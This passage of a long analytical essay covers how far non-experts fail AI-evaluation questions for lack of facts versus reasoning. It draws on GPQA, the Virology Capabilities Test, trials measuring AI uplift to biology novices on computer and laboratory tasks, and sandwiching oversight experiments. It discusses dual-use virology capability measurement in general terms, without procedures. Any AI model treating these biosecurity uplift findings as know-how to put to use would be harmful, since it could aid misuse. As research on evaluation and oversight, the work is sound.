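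Both views can be right, because people and models can get the same question wrong for different reasons. GPT-4o had learned a lot of chemistry, so better reasoning could raise its score considerably. A physicist with a PhD can reason well but has not studied the chemistry, and may get the same question wrong mainly for lack of knowledge. The o1 result shows what one model lacked, but it does not show that human non-experts lack reasoning. GPQA's validation procedure varied neither the non-experts' knowledge nor their reasoning, so their scores are consistent with either explanation.

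### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety found another way to write questions that are hard to answer by searching online. Their Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well AI models can help with practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what to do next.

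According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team building the test recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of almost six years. They contributed over 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was. The team then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. After review and filtering, 322 questions remained, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio reports 68 contributing experts, while AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports 57.

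In a guide for question writers, apparently from the same project, SecureBio set a stricter standard, asking for information that even a trained biologist from another field could not easily find through a fairly serious literature review. It paid for each completed question and offered $200 for referring a specialist who then contributed at least five questions good enough to keep. It barred writers from using large language models for their drafts, mainly to keep the material out of training data.

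Search fails for different reasons on the two tests. GPQA's writers could draw on anything in their field, including textbook material that a non-expert might find but not know how to use. The VCT asks for tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and from colleagues and seldom write down. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark* gives this as the reason the test is Google-proof. If no page contains the answer, even a perfect search won't find it, so failure on such a question points more clearly to missing facts than failure on GPQA does. However, many VCT questions also require interpreting an image, which takes skill as well as information.

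More of the knowledge may be written down than this suggests. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the VCT in 2025, about twice the average for expert virologists. SecureBio attributes this to models having combined scattered information from papers, online forums and patents. If this is right, much of the knowledge was written down, but a person with a search engine had no practical way to find the pieces and put them together.

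*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that the virologists, who had internet access, averaged only 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. The answer format differs from GPQA's, so 25% is not the chance level here. The low score reflects another difference in how questions were selected. GPQA's main and Diamond sets exclude questions if too few experts agreed with the answer after trying them, which raises the expert scores. The VCT could include a question if its reviewers approved the answer, even if most virologists would miss it. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying what a few experts agree on. The team also saw a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the answer key, so the key may sometimes be wrong.

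A non-expert who fails a VCT question may therefore lack something that most virologists lack too. GPQA is better suited to measuring the gap between experts and non-experts, since its experts score much higher. The VCT shares one problem with Diamond. SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching, so people without virology training should be expected to do badly on the rest with only a search engine, and a low score would be weak evidence of how useful the web is for virology in general.

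## Novices with the web and novices with a model

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured how well novices do on the Virology Capabilities Test and seven other task sets with only the web, and how much better they do when they can also use AI models. Researchers at the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities ran the study. GPQA doesn't allow this comparison because all its non-experts, who scored 34%, had the web and no model.

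### Participants and conditions

The study classed 57 participants as biology novices based on the backgrounds they reported. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered six sets of written questions over two months. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program in Python. They did two sets of coding tasks, usually one task each. The study's findings on the written questions, including how novices compare with experts, therefore depend on only ten people, the same number as in the web-only group of a study on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban.

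Each of the ten alternated between the two conditions from one task to the next, so differences in ability between people should not explain the results. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 47 programmers to one condition. In the web-only condition, participants could search freely but had to avoid language models, including the AI summaries above search results. In the assisted condition, they could also use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers.

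Participants had plenty of time. The limit was 90 minutes per question on four of the sets, four to six hours on three others, and 13 hours on the longest coding task. Every half hour, they submitted their current best guess and rated their confidence in it.

Experts had answered the questions in four of the sets, also without models. They could use any other resource except their colleagues, but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

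### The gain in accuracy

With models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. These figures are statistical estimates that adjust for variation in the data, rather than simple averages of the scores. Zhang and colleagues describe assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies.

The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying them by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives about 0.22, or 18% accuracy, which is about 3.6 times the starting accuracy. The odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies differ far more when people start from a higher score. For someone who is right half the time, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87,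 so if web-only accuracy is 5%, assisted accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 27%.

Assisted novices did better on seven of the eight sets. They also beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The exception was the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, where the experts scored 0.325 and the assisted novices 0.253. The table shows average scores out of 1 on two of the question sets and two of the coding tasks.

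| Task or question set | Web-only novices | Assisted novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 0.167 | 0.778 | no baseline |
| Long-Form Virology (key paper supplied) | 0.582 | 0.534 | no baseline |

The marking makes some of these gaps look larger than they would on an ordinary test. Each question in the virology and pathogen tests lists four to ten statements, and an answer is right only if it picks out all the true ones and no others. Suppose a question has six statements and a person judges each independently. Someone who is right about 61% of the statements will get 5% of the questions right, and someone who is right about 81% will get 28%. The fivefold gap on the virology test could therefore come from a much smaller gap in accuracy on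 single statements. Under the same assumptions, an expert who scores 22.2% would be right about 78% of the statements, slightly below the assisted novices' 81%.

Blind guessing also rarely works in this format. It succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. So the web-only virology score of 5.1% may include some lucky guesses, but very few of the assisted novices' right answers can be luck.

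### Learning from the model or copying it

A model can supply facts, explain how to reason from them, or give the answer. The rise in accuracy does not show which of these helped, and copying alone could account for all of it. On the virology test, o3 alone scored 43.8%. If novices copied a model that accurate on some questions and did no better than the web-only group on the rest, they would reach 27.7% by copying about 58% of the time, without learning anything. On the pathogen test, the assisted novices scored 0.413 and the models alone averaged 0.411, so copying an average model every time would have given about the same result.

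The novices' notes suggest a mixture. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label them. By its labels, 80.5% of assisted participants asked a model for the answer outright, 76.6% asked for explanations, and 83.1% said they had checked something in a model's output. These percentages fit counts out of 77, although only 57 people took part, so some people were presumably counted more than once. One participant noticed that two models contradicted each other and searched the web to resolve the contradiction. Another, working on the pathogen test, reported "more finding answers than learning the underlying principles".

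Participants and researchers also differ about what helped. After each task, 35% of assisted participants said the most useful help was explaining concepts, 25% said it was finding information, and only 12% said it was detecting errors. Yet the researchers estimate that with model access, the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error rose by 37 percentage points, while access made no clear difference to how often people did research or gave their own explanations. They conclude that error correction may explain the gain better than information gathering does.

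If so, the models helped with reasoning more than with facts. But the interval around the 37 points runs from 6 to 67, and the researchers' definition of a major error covers wrong facts as well as wrong inferences. The estimate also counts errors that people mentioned in their notes, and people who work with a chatbot may write more about errors. Assisted responses were about 38 words longer on average.

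### What more time added

Web-only scores stayed largely flat over time, while assisted scores rose on most of the sets. The web contains a great deal of biology, so if novices had mainly needed more time to find the right pages, their half-hourly guesses should have improved.

We would expect flat scores if novices could not get past one of the earlier steps, such as choosing search terms or understanding a page. The researchers published a few participants' notes, picked at random, and some from the web-only group suggest that understanding was the obstacle. One person found the available resources "far too complex for me to understand". Another watched a whole video course to learn what a single piece of software did. These novices had found relevant material, so a better search engine might not have helped them much. They still lacked the facts in the sense relevant here, because they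 could not understand them.

More mundane explanations are also possible. Participants could stop once they felt they had made no progress since their last half-hourly guess, so the later scores may come only from people who kept going. The ten who answered the written questions earned $28 an hour whatever they scored. The researchers cite this as a reason to trust that nobody cheated, but it also gave people little reason to keep working on a question they did not understand. And because an answer scored zero unless every statement was right, someone could learn a good deal in an hour without improving their score.

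The rise in assisted scores is also ambiguous, because a novice who keeps asking questions may come to understand the subject or may get a better answer from a third model.

### The task with the paper supplied

One task where the models did not help was Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour coding task. The researchers gave every participant the published paper on which the task was based and up to two hours to study it. The web-only group scored 0.582 and the assisted group 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, with the paper supplied, participants had to interpret literature rather than search for it. Scale AI likewise says that supplying the paper probably reduced the benefit of the models.

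This is the closest the study comes to the fact sheet in the 2×2 design described earlier. If novices usually fail because they cannot find the right source, giving everyone that source should remove most of the models' advantage, and the advantage did vanish. One web-only participant said a model seemed less necessary here than on other tasks because there was less information to find.

The inference is weaker than it looks, mainly because nobody attempted the task without the paper, so we don't know that the paper raised the web-only score. The 0.582 is well above the 0.167 on another coding task, but the tasks differ in content, length and marking. Perhaps web-only novices would have done fairly well on this one even without the paper.

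The sample was also small, with 15 participants listed for the task. If they were split about evenly and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so a real advantage of 0.1 for the assisted group could easily have gone undetected. The two groups tied on the first of the task's six parts, the assisted group did significantly better on the fourth, and the web-only group did better on the second, third and fifth. The assisted group's scores also fell slightly over time. The models may have helped people on some parts and misled them on others, which could produce similar totals even if finding the source was never the obstacle.

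Assisted novices beat the models' own average score on this task, but that result means little because of two further problems, which affect the comparison between groups less. The instructions for human participants left out a section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria on the last part, so the researchers marked people on the other seven and the models on all ten. Two of the four models they tested also left most or all of the prompts unanswered, which counted as zero.

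Even if the paper did remove the models' advantage, it may have supplied reasoning as well as facts, because a research paper also sets out a method whose steps a reader can follow without working them out. Both groups still missed more than 40% of the marks with the paper in front of them, so finding the source was clearly not the only difficulty. They could have lost those marks by misreading facts, drawing bad inferences or, since this was a coding task, making ordinary programming mistakes.

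The participants were also different people. Those who did this task had studied science or engineering, while most of the ten who answered the written questions had not. A paper that an engineer can follow might be of little use to someone with a film degree, so the result may not carry over to the question sets, where the web-only scores were lowest.

### Models without the novices

On most of the question sets, the best model working alone outscored the novices who had access to models. On the molecular biology test, the model scored 0.492 and the assisted novices scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the model scored 0.605 and the novices scored 0.422. The novices evidently rejected or failed to obtain many right answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

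The comparison is a little unfair to the novices, because the researchers could identify the best model only after marking the answers. A novice who has five models and doesn't know the subject has no obvious way to tell which one to believe, and about half of the assisted participants expressed doubt when comparing models' answers. Still, the gap on the molecular biology test is large enough to suggest that the novices' own judgement often made the result worse.

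Advising people to defer more to the model would raise their scores on these tests but, as Sudhir and colleagues argued, would not improve oversight. A study of oversight would have to report separately how often novices rejected wrong answers and how often they rejected right ones, because the overall score combines the two.

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Assisted novices scored 0.278, compared with 0.211 for the best model and 0.107 for the average model. The researchers take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on less structured tasks. If they are right, people and models together can do something neither can do alone, which is what Bowman and colleagues hoped sandwiching would achieve.

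This is weak evidence for that conclusion. The study used only 18 of these questions, with one participant listed for each, and five right answers give a score of 0.278. The 95% interval around that score runs from about 13% to 51%, which easily includes the best model's score. Some participants also found this set's questions posted in full online, as happened with one other set. The researchers stopped collecting data on it early as a result, but a few looked-up answers would have been enough to put the novices ahead.

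### Confidence and accuracy

Novices in both conditions were badly overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they were wrong more often than right, with average scores of about 0.35 for web-only participants and about 0.45 for those assisted by a model.

The assisted novices were better calibrated: their confidence was closer to their accuracy. At any level of confidence above 40%, they scored higher than the web-only group. But they were also more confident at every stage, and most of their ratings were close to the maximum. A better-calibrated group can still make more confident mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that assisted novices are certain of 50 answers in 100 and web-only novices of 20. With the scores above, the assisted novices will be certain and wrong about 27 times and the web-only novices about 13 times. For an evaluator whose approval is used to train or release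 a system, the number of confident mistakes may matter more than calibration.

### Other reasons for caution

The experts' scores are probably too low for a fair comparison, because they had at most half an hour per question while the novices had an hour and a half. Extra time did little for web-only novices, but experts know the vocabulary and the literature and might have used another hour well. The study also had no group of experts with models. It shows that a novice with a model can outscore an expert with less time and no model, but not that expertise no longer helps.

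Participants knew which condition they were in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. People who expected to fail without a model may have tried less hard, which would have widened the gap between the groups. The form they filled in afterwards asked the web-only group which obstacles a model might have helped them overcome. The researchers logged model use on their own platform but could not rule out that web-only participants used a model elsewhere, which would have made the gap look smaller than it was.

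The ten participants who alternated between conditions could have learned things from a model on one question that helped them on a later question without it. Some participants also had experience testing language models and writing prompts for them, so ordinary members of the public might gain less from a model. At least one participant's notes mention past laboratory work, which suggests that not every novice was a complete beginner.

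None of these problems seems large enough to explain a fourfold difference on the pathogen test. But they make the exact size of the gain uncertain, and the ranking of novices above experts even less certain.

### From answers to laboratory work

All of this took place at a computer. In a post published by the evaluation group METR (2026), one of the researchers on a second study writes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, but nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do practical work. The nonprofit Active Site tested this in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

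The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work with either the web alone or the web and the leading models of the time. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks without human guidance. The judges did not know which group had produced the results they were judging. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) achieved this.

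So few people succeeded that the result is imprecise. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could have swung it. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting one of 3. The trial would probably have detected an odds ratio as large as the 4.16 in Zhang's study, but it could have missed a modest effect.

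Other measures suggest that models helped modestly. The group with models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference, 69% against 55%, just missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the group with models reached 21 of them. They estimate, from an analysis of all the tasks together that they added afterwards, that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

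The models may have helped so much less than on the question sets because laboratory work takes a hands-on skill that text cannot convey. The earlier formula then needs another factor, h, the probability of carrying out a correct plan successfully. The chance of success becomes f × r × h, so a model that raises f and r to 1 still leaves it at h. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if they needed to see how something is done. Between the second and the eighth week, participants with models came to think that the models helped them less, while those without them increasingly believed that a model would have helped.

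On the one task in the trial with enough successes to analyse, each standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning nearly doubled a person's odds of success. Prior experience of biology made no visible difference. These results are only weak evidence that reasoning matters more than facts, because the researchers had recruited people with little experience of biology, which left little variation in which to detect an effect. They also gave the reasoning test at the end of the study, and people who concentrate well may do better at both the test and the task.

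A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), attributes less of the failure to poor hands-on skill. It examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models for one core task, which began with choices people could make entirely at the computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 assisted participants who got as far as requesting materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. This made it look as though most had known what to do but had been unable to do it.

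But the notebooks show that many of the 56 had asked for a mixture of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 29 of the 60 followed a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56. By this count, 31 people went wrong in planning and 17 afterwards. The 41% may overstate the whole group's hands-on skill, since people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the other 31 might have failed at the bench even with a workable plan.

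The models had frequently given wrong advice on these choices, and many novices acted on a plan that could not succeed. We can't tell from the counts whether they lacked the facts to see what was wrong with it or had the facts and didn't use them. More than half of those with a workable plan still failed, so hands-on skill is a real obstacle, but it accounts for less of the trial's result than it first seemed to. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, so a repeat of the trial might well show a larger benefit. A co-author of the original trial writes in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that we don't yet know whether these trials over- or underestimate real-world effects.

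## Supplying the facts directly

An evaluator who fails only for lack of facts should succeed once given the facts, so any remaining errors must have another cause. Most experiments that supply the facts use AI models as the solvers. A model can attempt the same questions with and without help, thousands of times if necessary, without remembering earlier attempts.

Such experiments can show whether a list of facts is enough for some solver to answer a question, and which ways of supplying facts make a fair test, but not how often people fail for lack of facts. A model has trained on far more chemistry than a physicist has ever read, so it may only need to be reminded of a fact that the physicist would have to be taught. A small model may also fail to follow an argument that the physicist would follow easily. The percentages from these experiments therefore describe models, though the problems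 of method apply to people too.

### Facts from a reasoning trace

Li and colleagues developed a method called KRUX (Knowledge & Reasoning Utilization eXams). A strong model, usually the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, first works through a question in writing, producing a reasoning trace. R1 then lists the facts in the trace as separate sentences that make sense without the question, which the researchers call "knowledge ingredients". For a problem about doubling an amount and converting cups to gallons, one ingredient is that a gallon contains 16 cups.

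To check the lists, the researchers inspected those from 300 traces and found none that referred to a particular answer option, gave away the answer or added anything that wasn't in the trace. They also gave models lists drawn from the models' own traces, and the scores barely changed. In the main test, they put R1's list into another model's prompt, just before the question. If the model's score rises, they infer that it lacked knowledge, and they attribute any remaining errors to limits in its reasoning.

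They tested two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with and without extra training on reasoning traces from mathematics and science. The table shows the models' accuracy on GPQA's main set of 448 questions and on three tasks from LAB-Bench.

| Model | GPQA, no help | GPQA, R1's facts | LAB-Bench, no help | LAB-Bench, R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 35.3% | 47.2% | 32.4% | 41.4% |
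| Qwen with reasoning training | 40.8% | 54.5% | 33.8% | 43.9% |
| Llama | 28.1% | 43.6% | 33.6% | 42.3% |
| Llama with reasoning training | 39.4% | 54.7% | 36.6% | 48.7% |

On both sets, the ordinary models did better with R1's facts than their reasoning-trained versions did without them. On GPQA, the facts raised Qwen's score by 12 points and Llama's by 15, while the training raised them by about 6 and 11. This doesn't show that facts generally matter more than reasoning, because the facts came from a much stronger model and the training was fairly light. The training that produced o1 seems to have added far more. Qwen's unaided 35% is close to the 34% scored by GPQA's human non-experts, but that is no reason to expect R1's facts to raise the humans' score by 12 points too.

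The table resembles the 2×2 design, with training in place of a worked chain of reasoning, so it allows a rough check of the earlier formula. The formula predicts that multiplying the chance-corrected scores with neither aid and with both aids gives the same product as multiplying those with facts alone and with training alone. The two products are fairly close for Qwen (0.054 and 0.062) but not for Llama (0.017 and 0.048). However, Llama's unaided score is so near chance that a small error in it would change the first product a lot.

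Even with the facts and the training, both models missed about 45% of the GPQA questions. Some of these errors may not be failures of reasoning, because where R1 got a question wrong, its list may lack the crucial fact or contain a false one. An earlier version of R1 scored 72% to 73% on Diamond in tests by Balachandran and colleagues.

### Do the lists give away the solution?

The check with models' own lists cannot detect a leaked answer. Suppose every list revealed its source's answer. A model reading its own list would repeat its own answer, so its score would stay the same. A model reading R1's list would copy R1's answer, and its score would rise a lot. Unchanged scores therefore show that the extraction added little of its own, but the lists could still have contained the answer.

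Li and colleagues publish the lists for one GPQA question, which asks which of four structures plays no part in a gene therapy. Qwen's list includes the statement that the therapy does not involve one of the four, which answers the question outright. R1's list is less direct, but it describes two of the four as uninvolved in the process the therapy relies on. A reader who knew no biology could guess between those two and have an even chance of being right.

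Qwen's entire gain of about 12 points could come from leakage in one list in six, if each of those lists gave away the right answer to a question on which the model would otherwise guess. Lists that only narrow four options to two would have to be about three times as common to have the same effect. The inspection of 300 traces makes frequent outright leaks unlikely, but people looking for the final answer could easily overlook a list that only narrows the options.

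The researchers also tested for leakage on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, by mixing each question's facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject. Across eight models, the average gain fell from 8.5 points to 5.6. The researchers take the remaining gain as evidence that the lists contain general knowledge instead of hints to the solution. However, each question's own facts were still in the prompt, so mixing would not have removed a leaked answer. Removing every sentence that mentions an answer option would be a more informative test. The loss of a third of the gain suggests that part of the lists' value came from having the relevant facts picked out.

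Some ingredients are also methods, so a solver who receives them receives some of the reasoning. The list for the cups-and-gallons problem includes the rule for converting a smaller unit to a larger one, and a second model's list for the same problem includes a warning about a common mistake. The gain also depends on which model writes the list. When three different models extracted lists from R1's traces, the lists raised Qwen's score on GPQA by between 8.5 and 13 points.

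Another experiment suggests that selecting facts is part of solving the problem. One version of Qwen was trained only on mathematics, so it should have learned little new science. Yet ordinary Qwen scored 63.7% on MMLU-Pro when given facts from that version's traces, compared with 59.0% when given facts from its own. When the researchers turned the facts into quiz questions, ordinary Qwen answered 82.5% correctly and the mathematics version 81.5%. Ordinary Qwen had apparently learned the facts about as well as the mathematics version but did not retrieve them when solving the problems.

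The quiz was multiple-choice, and recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. Similar averages also don't prove that Qwen knew the particular facts that produced the gain. But if the interpretation is right, Qwen is a real example of the problem raised earlier, that a gain from a fact sheet can overstate how many facts the solver lacked.

### Errors that remain

*ChemExplain* (2026) supplies facts more fairly. In its questions, a model must identify which feature of a molecule is mainly responsible for an effect. The researchers gave the models an expert-checked statement for every answer option, explaining how that feature could produce the effect and under what conditions. Since every option has a statement, a model can't find the right answer just by seeing which option is mentioned.

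The researchers had first sorted the models' errors by looking at their reasoning. On questions where the models had misread the molecule's structure, a written description of it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 20% to 80%. The statements of chemical knowledge likewise corrected errors that came from gaps in knowledge. Neither helped much when the model had read the structure correctly and knew the chemistry but misjudged which feature mattered most. The anticoagulant question that the computer science students failed on may have been difficult in a similar way.

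Results differ for questions that depend mostly on recall. *ListQA* (2026) asks models for lists of facts that meet certain conditions. Giving a model the source page helped far more than letting it think for longer. With the page, the strongest models did almost as well on complex questions as on simpler ones, but smaller models still struggled to combine the facts on it.

Solvers may also fail to use the facts they receive. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026), researchers supplied facts that conflicted with what models had learned. The models sometimes left out a necessary fact, which often caused errors in later steps. Even when they used every fact, some reached the wrong conclusion. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a simpler case, in which models correctly answered separate questions about two facts but sometimes compared them incorrectly.

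### Physics, chemistry and biology

The mix of causes can also vary within one question set. GPQA Diamond has 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology. Balachandran and colleagues found that the reasoning models of early 2025 did more than 25% better in physics than in the other two subjects. They suggest that many physics questions reduce to fairly simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology may depend more on knowledge, or on steps specific to the field, such as breaking down a reaction. The models wrote the most reasoning on chemistry questions, but still did worse on them than on physics questions.

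The higher-scoring models might have been better at physics to begin with, so a gap in scores doesn't show how much reasoning helped. OpenAI's results allow a before-and-after comparison between GPT-4o and o1.

| Subject (Diamond) | GPT-4o | o1 | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 82% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 41% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 20% |

GPT-4o scored 19 points higher in physics than in chemistry, but o1's training also raised the physics score more. The biology figures mean little because there were only 19 questions, so a gain of 7.6 points is between one and two questions.

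If o1's training improved its reasoning without adding facts, these scores put a limit on how often GPT-4o can have lacked the facts it needed. Since r cannot be more than 1, f must be at least o1's chance-corrected score, fr. In physics that score is 0.90, so GPT-4o already had the facts for at least 90% of the questions. Its own corrected score was 0.46, so most of its failures in physics were failures of reasoning.

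In chemistry, o1's corrected score is 0.53 and GPT-4o's is 0.20. By the same argument, GPT-4o had the facts for at least 53% of questions but failed to use them on about a third of all questions, so its chemistry score depended on reasoning as well as knowledge. The other 47% could reflect missing facts or reasoning that o1 still lacked.

"Chemistry" also covers very different tasks. *ScienceArena* (2026) tested models on recent science olympiads, where they scored 78.4% in physical chemistry but only 34.7% in stereochemistry, the study of how a molecule's atoms are arranged in space. Keeping track of that arrangement isn't a matter of looking up a fact, and it isn't much like the algebra in a physics problem. It may also be difficult to write out a worked chain of reasoning for a non-expert in chemistry. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that accepts an answer only if it can turn the reasoning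 into steps that a judge can check. On a sample of Diamond questions, it accepted answers to all seven in general physics but only seven of 22 in organic chemistry.

The difference between subjects has since narrowed. Interfaze's *GPQA Diamond*, a table from a company that sells its own model, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 93% in physics, 89% in chemistry and 80% in biology. Artificial Analysis measured an overall score for GPT-6 Astra that amounts to only about seven wrong answers. Better reasoning and broader knowledge could both have contributed, but the scores don't distinguish their effects.

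The way researchers choose questions can also affect what share of failures comes from missing facts rather than poor reasoning. Li and colleagues collected 1,260 science questions that one of two OpenAI models missed when it had little time to think but solved when it had more. They examined 80 of the failures and attributed 90% to reasoning. We would expect this, because a model that succeeds just by thinking longer must usually have had the facts. About 93% of the questions contained the kind of numbers that call for calculation, which fits the explanation for physics.

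### Execution and knowledge bottlenecks

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues tried to diagnose failures by cutting off a model's reasoning at a point such as halfway through and having the model continue from there eight times. If at least one continuation reached the right answer, they labelled the state an execution bottleneck, meaning the model could solve the problem, but not reliably. If none did, they labelled it a knowledge bottleneck, meaning the model needed information it could not reliably reach by thinking further.

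They then inserted a short text where each failed attempt had been interrupted. At knowledge bottlenecks, a relevant hint helped much more than a prompt to double-check, and a hint from an unrelated problem hardly helped. Knowledge bottlenecks were much more common on GPQA Diamond than on competition mathematics, as expected if science questions depend more on facts.

The label depends heavily on the number of continuations. If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding from a given point, eight continuations will all fail about 66% of the time, but 64 will all fail only about 4% of the time. When the researchers ran 64 continuations, 28 of the 76 states with no success in the first eight had at least one success. They accept that the label describes what a model can do in a limited number of attempts, not what information it contains.

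The researchers removed the answer options from the GPQA questions because eight blind guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 90% of the time. Nearly every failure would then look like an execution bottleneck.

It is less clear that a knowledge bottleneck reflects a lack of knowledge. For their main analysis, the researchers kept only problems that the model had solved in 25% to 75% of 16 full attempts. A model stuck at a knowledge bottleneck had therefore solved the same problem from scratch at least four times, so it can hardly have lacked the necessary facts altogether. It may instead have followed a wrong idea too far to recover.

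The hints don't settle whether the solver lacked facts or reasoning, because they came from a stronger model that had first solved the problem. For mathematics, they described the main strategy. A check for the exact wording of the answer found no real leaks, but a hint can redirect a solver without containing the answer. Hints also helped a good deal in the 28 states where the model had proved able to succeed on its own. The researchers take this to support their distinction, since prompts to reconsider helped much less there. It also means that a solver who benefits from a hint did not necessarily lack a fact.

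Asking for help can reduce the problem, whatever it is called. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to ask stronger models short questions. The stronger models could not see each problem and were told not to solve it. The share of hard problems that the small model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21% to 46%. Training it to search Wikipedia instead raised the share to 26%, although the searches returned much longer texts. Telling the untrained model that it could ask questions raised the share to 24%, so most of the benefit depended on learning when and what to ask.

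### People with a fact sheet

Two of the human experiments described earlier were partial tests of this kind. Si and colleagues gave people Wikipedia paragraphs, and Zhang and colleagues gave novices the key paper for one task. But checking a claim against an encyclopedia takes little specialist reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group that did the task without the paper. We can't tell from either result how a physicist would do on a GPQA chemistry question if given all the relevant facts.

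An experiment on that would be feasible. Suppose a fact sheet raised non-experts' accuracy from 34% to 46%, about as much as R1's facts helped Qwen. Researchers would need roughly 260 independent answers with the sheet and 260 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. GPQA's non-experts averaged 37 minutes per question, so the experiment would take about 320 hours of participants' time, and somewhat more if each person answers several questions.

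The fact sheet should cover every answer option, as in *ChemExplain*, and someone who has not seen the answer key should check whether the sheet gives the solution away. Evaluators would also need a quiz on its contents, since a physicist can read that a reaction proceeds "with inversion of configuration" and still not know what the product looks like.

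## Non-experts questioning a model by chat

Bowman and colleagues published the first sandwiching experiment in November 2022. They described chat as a "trivial baseline strategy", the obvious thing to try before more elaborate methods such as debate. Participants had no fact sheet or web access, only a chatbot that was often wrong. It had 52 billion parameters and was weak by today's standards. People working with the model outscored both people alone and the model alone, and researchers still disagree about why.

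### Unknown facts and unread text

The experiment used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU draws on practice tests for school, university and professional exams in 57 subjects, and many of its questions require specialised knowledge. QuALITY asks about a story or article of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes with a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read properly.

Unaided participants were likely to lack information on both tasks, but for different reasons. Someone who has never studied property law can't work out what "negative covenant" means from an MMLU question alone. On QuALITY, everything participants needed was on the screen, but they didn't have time to read it, and they usually couldn't find the answer with a quick keyword search. In an earlier test, well-motivated people who had only 45 seconds with the text did not answer reliably.

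QuALITY also comes close to showing that its participants lacked facts rather than reasoning. Its questions need no specialist training, and the best published result for people with unlimited time is 93.5%. Most people who fail in five minutes would therefore probably succeed if they had read the text. MMLU has no such comparison, and an expert who does well on it has both the facts and years of practice in using them.

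The tasks also differ in how far people can check the model's answers. Participants can search a story for a sentence the model quotes, but without web access, they can only check its definition of a legal term by asking it again.

### Participants and procedure

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues did not allow web searches or other outside help in the unaided condition, so people had to answer from memory or, on QuALITY, by skimming. No group had only a search engine, so some of the model's benefit on MMLU may be what any good reference work would have provided.

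On MMLU, the model received only what the participant typed, while on QuALITY it also had the whole text from the start, but not the question. A reset button cleared the model's memory of the conversation but left the transcript visible to the participant. Participants earned at least $20 an hour and got no bonus for right answers, though the researchers say all of them worked seriously and sent several pages of comments.

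Participants saw the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which strategies worked. The researchers acknowledge that this removes one of the main difficulties of overseeing a model, which is that nobody tells evaluators when they are wrong. The feedback does not seem to have taught participants much over time, since their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. They may still have learned within the first few questions roughly how far to trust the model.

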